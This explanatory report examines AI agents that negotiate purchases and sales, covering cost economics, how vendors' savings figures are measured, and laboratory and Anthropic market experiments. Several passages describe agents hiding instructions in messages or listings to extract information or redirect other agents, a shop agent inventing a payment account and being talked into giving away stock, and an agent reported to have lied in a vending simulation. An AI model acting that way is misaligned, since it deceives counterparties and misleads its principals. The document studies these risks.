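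A deal is worth making only if its surplus exceeds what the two sides spend on reaching it. Suppose a machine shop with an idle afternoon could make a batch of brackets for a manufacturer, with a surplus of $400. If their staff would spend $600 worth of time finding each other and agreeing on terms, the shop stays idle. If two agents can do it for $30, the deal goes ahead and leaves $370 to share. Deals that fail because both sides keep their limits secret would still fail if bargaining were cheaper.

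So far, the commercial evidence shows that companies using agents negotiate more often, but there is little evidence on whether they also trade more. Walmart renegotiated contracts with existing suppliers. Holland says most of the new events on Keelvar's platform cover purchases that companies used to make from a single quote or an expiring rate card. Companies presumably would have made those purchases anyway. Some of the events will have moved an order to a supplier with lower costs, which is a gain for the economy, while others will only have lowered the price that the same supplier receives.

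Shahidi and colleagues also expect congestion. Once AI can write tailored cover letters with almost no effort, for example, employers receive so many applications that it becomes harder to pick the right candidate. Requests for quotes could cause the same problem. If a quote takes half an hour to prepare and every buyer asks three suppliers, the suppliers together spend 1.5 hours on quotes for each order. If every buyer's agent asks 30 suppliers, they spend 15 hours. Suppliers would have to raise prices, ignore most requests or get agents of their own. Charging a small fee per request would also help, much as the internet company Cloudflare now lets websites charge AI programs for visiting their pages. Holland reports that response rates and bids per event have both risen on Keelvar as automation spread, so congestion doesn't seem to be a problem there yet.

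A buyer's advantage may disappear once suppliers have agents too. Shahidi and colleagues warn that adopting an agent can make sense for each company even if the overall result is poor, and that agents might only redistribute gains. Suppose the manufacturer's agent lowers the price of a part from $9.20 to $9.00, saving $2,000 on the order. The supplier then buys an agent that raises the price back to $9.20. If each company pays $600 for its agent, they have spent $1,200 between them, the price is unchanged, and neither can safely give up its agent. They would come out ahead only if the agents also saved staff time or found better terms. Competition should make basic agents cheap, but Shahidi and colleagues note that if more computing power makes an agent bargain better, its price could rise with the stakes of the deal.

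### Savings compared with what?

Most published savings figures come from companies that sell agents or from customers describing their own projects. One of Pactum's 2021 plans gave it a share of the gains, so it had a direct interest in how large they were. The figures may still be true, but the choice of baseline can change them a great deal. Suppose a software licence cost $100,000 last year, the seller asks for $120,000 and the agent settles at $105,000. The agent saved 12.5% of the asking price, but the buyer is paying 5% more than last year.

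Vertice's average saving of 18% over more than 4,000 negotiations is hard to interpret because it may include savings from buying less. In one of its examples, the seller wanted the customer to buy 20% more licences, the agent showed that usage was falling, and the contract closed 11.8% below the previous year's spending. Part of that reduction may come from buying fewer licences, which a careful buyer could have done without negotiating the price.

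None of the figures for Walmart, Honeywell or Vertice comes with a control group of similar suppliers that the agent did not negotiate with. Walmart's saving of 1.5% would be impressive if market prices for carts and fleet services rose by 5% during its pilot, but no achievement if they fell by 2%. Pactum asks new customers for a list of 250 to 300 suppliers so that it can select the best 150 for the pilot. This is a sensible way to start, but the results will probably look better than those of a rollout to everyone. For a proper test, the customer could choose 150 suppliers from the same list at random, handle the rest as usual, and compare what it pays the two groups a year later.

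Savings per negotiation appear modest. Pactum reports that its agents for supplier-wide campaigns have won more than $21 million in discounts over more than 50,000 negotiations, or about $420 each, not counting gains from longer payment terms. That is close to the $510 per supplier approached in the example of the company with 800 small suppliers. Keil's claim that a 1% saving on purchases is worth as much as 10% more sales is harder to accept, because at a 10% profit margin it holds only for a company that spends its entire revenue on purchases. If purchases come to 60% of revenue and the agents handle only tail spend, a fifth of those purchases, a 1% saving on that fifth is worth about as much as 1.2% more sales.

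Keil also argues that even an imperfect agent carries almost no risk, because the alternative is no negotiation at all. This holds only if the agent can't accept worse terms than the company already has. Liang and Xu point out that automation spreads systematic errors across many contracts just as readily as it spreads gains.

Finally, a buyer's saving may just be a supplier's loss. A supplier that earns 5% on its sales to Walmart and grants a 3% discount gives up 60% of its profit from that customer. Supplier surveys don't settle whether this happens. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that about 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator, and Pactum now gives 82%. But many of these suppliers had never had a human negotiator at Walmart, and a supplier can prefer a chatbot to a tough buyer while liking its old contract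 better than either. Measuring how much of a saving is new value requires knowing both sides' reservation prices, which researchers can set in a laboratory but companies keep secret.

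## How well do AI agents bargain with each other, and which side gains?

In a laboratory test, Liang and Xu ran 9,840 supply negotiations between AI agents running on nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

### Forty units or eighty

The game comes from a 2015 paper by Feng and colleagues. A supplier makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The supplier knows only that high and low demand are equally likely. The buyer and supplier take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

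The buyer earns $60 for each unit it sells, minus its payment to the supplier. The supplier earns that payment minus $30 for each unit it makes. Each sold unit adds $30 to the surplus the two sides share and each unsold unit wastes $30, so a larger order makes sense as long as the last unit has at least an even chance of selling. The best order therefore equals average demand, which is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. If demand follows a bell curve with the standard deviation of 10 units that Liang and Xu chose, these orders produce surpluses of about $2,160 and $960.

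A buyer with high demand may gain by pretending that demand is low. Suppose the buyer is so impatient that it would get only 10% of the surplus whether or not it pretends. If it admits to high demand, it earns $216. If it pretends, it buys 40 units for about $2,065, sells them all for $2,400 and earns $335. A more patient buyer that would get half the surplus earns $1,080 by being honest and only $720 by pretending. With these numbers, the buyer earns more by pretending when its share of the surplus would be below about 20%.

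Liang and Xu compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its own strategy, and the supplier revises its beliefs about demand after each offer it receives. If the buyer goes first, the two agree at once. If the supplier goes first, a high-demand buyer accepts its offer, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer and settles in the second round. Negotiations in this equilibrium last 1.25 rounds on average. The agents' prompts included every number and formula but not the equilibrium strategy.

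### Nearly every deal closes, but late

The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, before accounting for delay. The three flagship models, each provider's strongest in the study, captured 98.9% of the surplus, while the three weakest, which Liang and Xu call baseline models, captured 91.0%. Most of the lost surplus came from deals for the wrong quantity, and about a quarter came from failed negotiations. The payment doesn't affect the total surplus because it only moves money between the two sides.

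Human negotiators also do well in games like this. Liang and Xu cite experiments by Davis and Hyndman in which people with private information usually agreed without much delay. Liang and Xu also cite Kirshner and colleagues, who found that language models are more eager than people to reach agreement. This eagerness makes bargaining more efficient, but it may also make the split more unequal.

The agents were slow, taking an average of 2.98 rounds. Suppliers that went first typically proposed about 60 units, halfway between the 40 that suits a buyer with low demand and the 80 that suits one with high demand. Liang and Xu attribute the extra rounds to this habit, but it can't be the whole explanation. Negotiations that the buyer opened took just as long, even though buyers opened with close to the right quantity, averaging 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low. The agents presumably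 spent many of the extra rounds haggling over the payment.

They also misjudged when to bluff. Liang and Xu classified the strategy behind each turn and found that high-demand buyers imitated low-demand ones in about 14% of their turns on average. These buyers bluffed least often when they were impatient, which is when bluffing benefits them.

The estimated loss from delay depends on the assumed discount factor, which Liang and Xu set between 0.4 and 0.9 per round for each side. At 0.9, a deal in the third round keeps 81% of its value, and at 0.4 it keeps 16%. With these discounts, delay consumed 21–34% of the possible surplus, and the ranking of the models changed. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship model, captured 98.7% of the surplus before discounting but took 3.75 rounds, the most of any model. After discounting, it captured only 50.8%, less than any baseline model.

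Liang and Xu treat these losses as a stress test, because a round between two language models takes seconds. In the order for 10,000 parts, the manufacturer's gain shrinks by about 5% a day, so an extra 1.73 rounds at ten seconds each would cost the two companies less than a dollar of their $16,000. But if a person has to approve every offer, a round can easily take a day, and the same extra rounds would cost the manufacturer about 8.5% of its gain and the supplier about 17%.

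### Contracts that lose money

Baseline models signed loss-making contracts in 19.2% of their deals, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the flagships. The prompts contained the profit formulas and instructed every agent to reject any deal with a negative profit.

Two older models without built-in reasoning, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for nearly all of the 138 loss-making contracts. GPT-4o-mini signed one in 36% of its deals. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, the one baseline model that can reason through a problem before answering, did so in 2.9%. In 109 of the 138 contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn, and in the other 29 the supplier sold below cost. The supplier can check for a loss more easily because it only needs to multiply a quantity by $30, while the buyer has to estimate how many units it will sell.

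Zero losses in 720 deals is statistically compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 0.4%. When Liang and Xu paired flagship models from different providers, three of 1,440 deals lost money for one side, all with Qwen3-Max as the supplier. At that rate, a company running 2,000 negotiations would sign about four loss-making contracts. An automatic profit check would catch them if the company's cost and sales figures were right.

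### The best buyer was the worst seller

Neither side has a general advantage. When each of the nine models bargained with a copy of itself, buyers got 53.5% of the surplus on average, and going first made almost no difference. But buyers' share varied widely by provider. It was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

Liang and Xu then had the three flagships bargain with each other. The table gives the buyer's percentage of the surplus in each pairing.

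| Buyer's agent | GPT-5.2 selling | Gemini-3-Pro selling | Qwen3-Max selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54.3 | 53.9 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1 | 61.2 | 91.4 |

Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest model in mixed pairs, partly because it averaged 66.7% as a buyer against the other two models. But that average includes negotiations with Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller. Qwen3-Max's own average doesn't, because a model can't face itself in a mixed pair. When buyers are compared against the same seller, as in each column of the table, Qwen3-Max does best in all three columns. It is also the worst seller against every buyer, so a company that chose it for how well it buys could regret using it for sales.

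The models' written reasoning gives some idea of why they differ. Gemini-3-Pro's opening offers claimed 82–92% of the surplus. GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering costs. As a seller, Qwen3-Max mostly added a margin to its costs and made passive counteroffers. Liang and Xu can't tell whether training data, safety training or something else produced these behaviors. The differences between providers persisted when agents could exchange only numbers, so they don't depend on persuasive language. With numbers alone, the agreement rate fell slightly, to 96.4%, and efficiency fell to 92.8%.

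In 480 negotiations between two models from the same provider, the stronger model, GPT-5.2, did better than the smaller GPT-5-mini in both roles. As the buyer, GPT-5.2 got 52.3% of the surplus, while GPT-5-mini got only 35.2% in that role. As the seller, GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 per negotiation, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 held out almost half a round longer when selling, so its slowness was at least partly useful.

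### Patience by instruction

In Rubinstein's model, the more patient side gets more of the surplus. The language models followed this pattern, but every split was closer to even than the theory predicts. When the supplier was more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9 to the buyer's 0.4, the buyer should have received about 13% of the surplus but got 40%. With the factors reversed, the buyer should have received about 91% but got 71%. If these splits carried over to the order for parts, the price would be $9.36 in the first case and $8.87 in the second, a difference of about $4,900 on the order.

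Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share to patience. But the four factors they analysed (patience, the strength of the model, the level of demand and who went first) together explain only 15% of the total variation, of which patience accounts for 14 percentage points. The choice of provider was not one of the four, so the 90% doesn't show that patience matters more than provider. Better evidence for that comes from negotiations between flagship models from different providers, where changing the patience settings moved the buyer's share by about 35 percentage points, while swapping which model bought and which sold moved it by 7 to 18.

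A company can write any level of patience into its agent's prompt, so Liang and Xu tested whether it should write the true figure. When the principal's real discount factor was 0.9, all nine models did best as sellers, on average, when the prompt gave that figure. As buyers, five of the nine did better when the prompt understated the principal's patience, although Rubinstein's formula would suggest the opposite. Part of the reason may be that agents with less patience settled sooner. When the real factor was 0.7, seven models did better as sellers when the prompt exaggerated it to 0.9.

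Choosing the best setting for each case raised buyers' payoffs by about 75 on average and sellers' by about 18, in a game where the surplus averages about 1,560. These figures probably overstate the gains, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results. The agents also knew how patient each side was, but a real supplier won't see the buyer's prompt. Only one side changed its setting at a time, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain if both did.

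Removing patience from the prompts did not change the main pattern. The agents took about four rounds instead of 3.4 and captured about as much of the surplus as before.

### The same bicycle for $38 and $65

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has tested stronger agents against weaker ones with real goods. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran for 69 employees in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted items and haggled in the office's messaging system, and nobody could intervene.

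Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most powerful model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, and did not know which model they had. People exchanged the goods after only one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

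Participants with the stronger model, Opus, did better. They completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got on average $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

Those two price effects nearly cancel, so the price would barely change if both sides of a deal upgraded from Haiku to Opus. The extra deals are a more plausible gain for everyone, although Opus's advantage in selling any particular item was not statistically significant.

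The participants who lost out didn't seem to notice. They rated each deal's fairness on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Anthropic also asked participants to rank the results of all four runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The sample is too small to prove that people can't tell the difference, but these participants could compare both outcomes, which a company with one agent never can.

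Some participants asked for a friendly agent and others for an aggressive one. Sellers with aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, aggression had no significant effect on sale prices or on the chance of a sale. The agents did follow instructions about style, and one that was asked to be an exasperated cowboy haggled as one throughout.

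### A book from a five-minute chat

Anthropic repeated the experiment with tighter controls in *Project Swap*, published in September 2026. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. Claude chatted with each of them for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and their agents then traded the books. Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

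In one experiment, half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also help everyone get a book they liked. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* reports that there were 201 participants and that the cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. However, the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while replacing Haiku with Opus raised the score by 0.12.

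Anthropic based these scores on Claude's ranking of the books for each person. When participants ranked ten books themselves, Claude's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. An agent can therefore be very good at getting a book that its owner doesn't especially want, and a better model probably benefited people less than 0.12 suggests. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners, and that the agents traded well with the information they had.

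Something similar happened in the first experiment, when an agent bought a participant the exact snowboard he already owned. A procurement agent may have better records, but a company's stock system may not show how much the head of a business unit would pay for delivery a week earlier.

### A contest between prompts

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues held the model fixed and varied the prompts. People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, tested them against each other, revised them and entered them in a tournament. The final version covers 182,812 negotiations and 286 participants, according to Liang and Xu. MIT Sloan (2026) announced its publication in the journal PNAS in June. The agents negotiated over a chair, a lease and a job offer. In the lease and job negotiations, both sides could gain by trading one term for another.

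The prompts affected how well the agents did. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered about 120,000 negotiations, the researchers had a language model score how much each prompt emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and attention to the other side's needs. In the negotiations with several terms, agents with warmer prompts earned more points and created more value with their counterparts, mainly because they reached agreement more often. When there was a deal, agents with warmer prompts got less from it, and agents with more dominant prompts got more.

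An agent that wins 55% of each deal's surplus but closes only 75% of its negotiations averages 41% overall, while one that settles for 45% and closes 95% averages 43%. The warmer agent comes out ahead only because the dominant one loses so many deals. Liang and Xu's flagship models closed every deal, so warmth may do little to help agents like these and could still reduce their share. The comparison isn't exact, because the contest explicitly reminded agents that they could walk away.

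The winning entry combined standard advice on preparing for a negotiation with instructions to reason step by step. Other techniques relied on the counterpart being a machine. Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents got the other agent to reveal private information by hiding instructions in its messages. A human negotiator would probably have just found those messages strange.

### Does the stronger model win, and do instructions matter?

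Anthropic's experiments suggest that a better model gets a better deal, and Liang and Xu found the same when they paired a strong OpenAI model with a weak one, with the stronger model winning in both roles. They argue that this advantage doesn't hold across providers, and that a provider's bargaining habits can override a model's capability. But across providers, they paired only flagship models. Those results show that roughly equal models can bargain very differently, but not that a weak model can beat a strong one from another company. For now, a company choosing between one provider's models should expect the larger one to get better prices. To choose between providers, it would have to test the particular pairing and role.

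The studies also seem to disagree about how much instructions matter. They mattered a great deal in the prompt contest, where every agent ran on the same model and only the instructions differed. According to the earlier version of the paper, that model was GPT-4o-mini, which signed so many loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's study. A weak model gains a lot from being told to prepare and to reason step by step. Newer models already reason before answering, so the same advice probably helps them less.

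The studies also tested different kinds of instructions. Anthropic varied the agent's attitude, such as friendliness or ruthlessness, and found little effect. Liang and Xu varied a number that changes the agent's goal. An agent with a discount factor of 0.4 is told to treat one round of waiting as a 60% loss, so it has good reason to give in. The asking prices in Project Deal were also numbers, and higher ones were associated with higher sale prices, although people with better goods may simply have asked for more. These results fit the idea that a company should worry less about whether its agent sounds tough and more about the limits and values in its mandate.

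If better models get better deals, the choice of model could also widen the gap between large and small companies. Vaccaro told the Financial Times, as Clubic reports, that agents could help people who never had the time or money for a negotiator, but could increase inequality if the wealthy get the best ones first. OpenAI already reserves its personal agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra, for subscribers to its more expensive plans. A supplier with thin margins faces a similar choice between a cheap model and a good one, and its buyer can usually afford more. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers suggested agents might need certification, as brokers need licences, and a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

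### From ping-pong balls to supply contracts

Project Deal's price effects don't scale up to supply contracts, because its participants traded things like a bag of 19 ping-pong balls for $3. An Opus seller's extra $2.68 is about 13% of the average price of $20. On the $90,000 order for parts, 13% would be about $12,000, or three-quarters of the surplus. Owners of second-hand goods may accept almost any price, but the bargaining range for standard parts is narrow, so a better agent has less room to improve the price. Shares of the surplus, which Liang and Xu measure, are a better guide.

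In their experiment, the agents knew the production cost and the resale price, while a real buyer rarely knows its supplier's costs. Neither side could turn to another company, although in procurement the next-best quote usually sets the reservation price. Each negotiation also stood alone, so the scores don't reflect that a supplier that gives up most of the surplus on one order may decline the next or reduce quality. The colleagues in Anthropic's office presumably had some reason to stay on good terms, but their agents did the bargaining, and Anthropic measured only one week of trading.

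All of these settings also gave people fairly little incentive to manipulate the other side's agent. Anthropic did not try to make its marketplace adversarial, and it warns that companies would have stronger incentives to manipulate each other's agents. The hidden instructions in Vaccaro's contest appeared even though the prizes were only public recognition and training. Suppliers competing for a $90,000 order could put far more effort into finding messages that make a buyer's agent concede.

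However, Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off that commercial systems use. Their 19.2% rate of loss-making contracts therefore shows how a weak model performs when its prompt is the only safeguard. It doesn't predict results for companies like Walmart, whose software doesn't let a language model improvise the terms.

An agent that signs acceptable contracts at mediocre prices is a harder problem for a supervisor. Suppose the shares in the table carried over to the order for parts, and the supplier's agent ran on GPT-5.2. The manufacturer would pay about $9.39 a part if its own agent ran on GPT-5.2, $9.13 with Gemini-3-Pro and $9.05 with Qwen3-Max. All three prices are below the $10.00 ceiling, so any of them would pass an automatic check and probably satisfy a buyer reading the contract. Yet the highest and lowest prices differ by about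 $3,400 an order. The manufacturer would have to run the same negotiation with several agents to discover this difference, as Anthropic did with its four parallel markets.

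## What mistakes do agents make in a single deal?

When an agent pays a mediocre price, its principal may never notice the mistake. Other mistakes are easier to see, and some cost far more. The table gives examples from the order for 10,000 parts, where the manufacturer will normally pay at most $10.00 per part and the supplier needs at least $8.40.

| Mistake | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | The supplier's agent reads its floor of $8.40 a part as $8.40 for a case of ten, and sells at $9.00 a case. | The supplier loses $75,000. |
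| Breached limit | The manufacturer's agent accepts $10.30. | The manufacturer pays $3,000 more than another source would charge. |
| Overpayment within the limit | The manufacturer's agent accepts $9.80 from a supplier that would have taken $8.80. | The manufacturer pays $10,000 more than it had to. |
| Invented promise | The supplier's agent promises delivery in four weeks when it takes six. The price is $9.00 and the penalty is 0.5% of the invoice per day. | The supplier owes $6,300, which is more than its $6,000 gain from the deal. |
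| Endless haggling | The manufacturer's ceiling is only $8.20, so no deal is possible, but neither agent gives up. | $82,000 of the manufacturer's budget stays reserved. |
| Deference to manipulation | The supplier's agent falsely says that the price goes up at midnight, and the manufacturer's agent raises its offer from $9.00 to $9.40. | The manufacturer pays $4,000 more. |

Fixed code can stop an agent from breaching its limit by comparing the price with that limit, and from haggling endlessly by counting rounds. In the other four examples, the price stays within the limit the software has on file, so the deal passes both checks.

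### Breaking a limit

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured how often agents break their limits when they haggle over consumer products. They collected 100 real electronic devices, vehicles and properties with their retail prices, and had GPT-4o estimate the wholesale price of each. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale price. The buyer's instructions were to reject any price above its budget, and the seller's were to reject any price below wholesale. The buyer opened the negotiation, which could last up to 30 rounds.

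Each of nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba played both roles against all nine, including itself. Each pair bargained over 50 of the products at five budget levels, from 20% above retail down to 20% below wholesale, where the right outcome is no deal.

Depending on the model, buyers went over budget at rates of 0.36% to 11.76%, and sellers sold below wholesale at rates of 0.31% to 7.91%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had the highest rates in both roles. As a seller, it sold at a loss almost 18.5% of the time when the buyer's budget was below wholesale. The lowest rates are hard to interpret because GPT-4o also read each conversation to extract the price and decide whether the buyer had accepted, and a few misreadings could be counted as overspending or selling below wholesale.

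These rates are out of date. In May 2026, *TERMS-Bench* reported results for 13 models, all but one of them among the strongest available, in 1,800 negotiations each. In a third of the negotiations, the two sides' limits left no room for a deal. The simulated counterpart never broke its own limit, so a deal could happen only if the model broke its limit. Twelve models never did, and Qwen3.6-Plus did once in 600 negotiations. Seven models committed no serious violations of any kind, such as offering a price beyond their limit, and the worst committed them in about 2% of its negotiations.

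Much of this improvement seems to come from letting models reason before they answer. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents tried to sell a product to one of three simulated buyers with hidden budgets. One version of Qwen3-30B offered or accepted a price below cost in 38.3% of negotiations without reasoning and 3.9% with it. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning never did so in 256 negotiations, though its true error rate could still be about 1%. Liu and colleagues then trained another version of Qwen3-30B, rewarding it for profit and penalising it for breaking instructions. Its rate of below-cost errors fell from about 25% to 0.5% within the first 12 training steps.

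Agents have more trouble staying within a limit when they have to calculate it themselves. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest over-budget rate of the nine models that Zhu and colleagues tested, although it also closed few deals. It also committed no serious violations in the main *TERMS-Bench* test. In both tests, it received the limit as a number. In another *TERMS-Bench* test, it had to calculate the limit from a resale value, handling costs and a fixed overhead, and 32.6% of the deals it closed lost money. It also signed many of the loss-making contracts that Liang and Xu recorded in a game where buyers had to estimate their sales. A company with a cheap model should probably calculate the limit in code and put the result in the mandate.

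### Haggling too long, or not enough

Some of Zhu and colleagues' negotiations reached round 30 without a deal or a refusal. This happened mostly with weak buyer agents on low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. These agents kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one. At ten seconds a round, this wastes only five minutes. But without a round limit, the manufacturer's agent could keep its budget tied up and put off asking another supplier.

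Giving up too early can be more expensive. In the *TERMS-Bench* test with costs and overheads, GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of the possible purchases. Counting its bad deals too, it missed out on 80% of the available profit, compared with 29% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50% for the best simple rule for lowering or raising offers.

### Paying too much within the limit

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, some buyers with large budgets paid more than the retail price. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and the two Qwen models sometimes did this, while the DeepSeek models and OpenAI's newer models never did. Often the seller first asked about the buyer's budget. Buyers had instructions not to reveal it unless necessary, but many revealed it anyway. The seller then set a price close to the budget, even when that was above retail, and the buyer accepted.

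Buyers with larger budgets also haggled less. The average discount differed by almost nine percentage points between budget levels, and buyers with the largest budgets got the smallest discounts. Part of that gap is automatic, because a buyer with a low budget can close only at a low price. Still, the result suggests a company shouldn't enter its spending limit as the agent's reservation price. If a manager has approved $12.00 a part but another supplier charges $10.00, an agent that knows only the $12.00 figure may settle at $11.00.

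Newer models rarely make such crude mistakes, but they still differ in how much they pay. The 12 strong models in *TERMS-Bench* each reached a deal in at least 95% of the negotiations where one was possible, but their average share of the surplus ranged from 52% to 69%. That difference would be worth about $2,750 on the order for parts.

### The first acceptable offer

An agent can also overpay because it stops looking too soon. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents order from restaurants or hire contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating, and an order missing even one of these is worth nothing. The customer's agent searches for businesses, messages them, receives proposals and pays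 for one. Search results contain only names and descriptions, so the agent has to ask businesses about everything else.

Customers' agents chose the first proposal to arrive 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and conclude that speed mattered more than quality. But the smallest advantage they report is only 4.5-fold, since GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% when hiring contractors.

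These percentages alone don't show how much quality an agent would give up for speed, because taking the first of three equally good proposals doesn't hurt the customer. An experiment in which the search returned 100 businesses instead of three gives better evidence of a loss. The customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. Bansal and colleagues suspect that poorly matched businesses often replied early, and that the agents accepted their proposals before hearing from better ones.

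Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer models on the selling side. The seller could send only seven messages, at most three to any one buyer, and had to find out who would pay most. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning contacted nearly all of the buyers, but only 38.2% of its deals were with the one with the largest budget. Choosing at random would have given 33%. Their specially trained model found the best buyer in 99.5% of its deals. In a different market with five buyers and more informative opening bids, the trained model's rate fell to 70.7%, while GPT-5.1 without reasoning reached 69.1%, mostly by pursuing the highest early bid. So following early bids hurts the seller mainly when those bids are a poor guide to who will pay most.

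If buyers' agents reward fast replies, suppliers have a reason to remove human checks. Suppose one supplier has a person approve each quote, which takes an hour, while a competitor's agent replies in ten seconds. The manufacturer's agent accepts the competitor's $9.20 before the first supplier can offer $8.90. The manufacturer pays $3,000 more than it would have if it had waited, and the first supplier loses the order.

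When buyers reward speed, dropping the check can be rational for a supplier even if the check works. If the check prevents a $20,000 mistake in one order out of 100, it is worth $200 an order. If replying first raises the supplier's chance of winning from 10% to 80%, and winning is worth $5,000, then replying first is worth $3,500. Bansal and colleagues recommend that people keep control of high-stakes transactions. A supplier that follows this advice when its competitors don't will lose business to them, unless buyers stop rewarding speed. Buyers can do that by setting a deadline and comparing every offer that arrives before it.

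### Tungsten cubes below cost

Anthropic's *Project Vend* had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real business, a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, for about a month in 2025. It looked for products, ordered them from wholesalers, set prices and chatted with customers. Andon Labs, an AI safety company and Anthropic's partner in the experiment, stocked the shelves and secretly played the wholesaler.

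The shop lost money. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and the model quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Its biggest loss came from buying a lot of them and pricing them below what it had paid. It also missed an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. The model replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a while, it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.

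Customers also talked the model into discounts and free items, including a cube. It gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all of its customers. At that discount, any item marked up by less than a third sells at a loss. When an employee questioned the policy, the model agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but brought them back within days. Anthropic suspected that Claude was too willing to agree because it had been trained as a helpful assistant, and that Claude lacked the right tools.

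In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company upgraded the shopkeeper to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also added customer records, a web browser for checking suppliers' prices and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. New instructions made the model check prices and delivery times before it gave a quote. Weeks with losses became rare. The model and the tools changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed, but Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes.

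A second agent, which acted as the shop's chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

The shop still had trouble with customers who tried to trick it. One engineer proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January. Both agents were ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. A price check would not have caught the problem, because the price was reasonable. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the shop, and they persuaded the agent to give away its entire inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity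 Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

### Giving in

In the Microsoft market, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to manipulation. Some businesses advertised fake awards, spread scare stories about competitors or hid instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. These tricks worked on several weaker models, which often sent every payment to the dishonest business when it used hidden instructions. The market's results probably differed from the shop's because each business in the market had one fixed description, while Anthropic's staff could keep talking and try something else when a trick failed. A supplier's agent can also keep trying new tricks in a long negotiation.

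An agent told to bargain hard won't necessarily do so. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* compares hard-line carriers that followed fixed rules with carriers that ran on a small language model prompted with a description of the same character. Against the same buying strategy, 4.4% of the fixed-rule carriers and 52.9% of the language-model carriers reached a deal.

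Stronger models also respond to tone. In *TERMS-Bench*, all 13 models won about 1 to 6 percentage points less of the surplus when the counterpart's messages gave honest clues about its attitude than when they gave none. A good negotiator would use such clues to get a better price, but these models tended to concede too much when the messages were warm and to bargain badly under pressure.

Training a model to be less polite could also make it more willing to lie. Andon Labs also runs a simulation in which models manage a vending machine business for a year. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Claude Opus 5 lied while achieving the best result so far. In procurement, lying could look like success at first. If the manufacturer's agent invents a competing quote and gets 20 cents off each part, it saves $2,000, and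 the principal may not learn of the lie until the supplier does.

### What a better model can't fix

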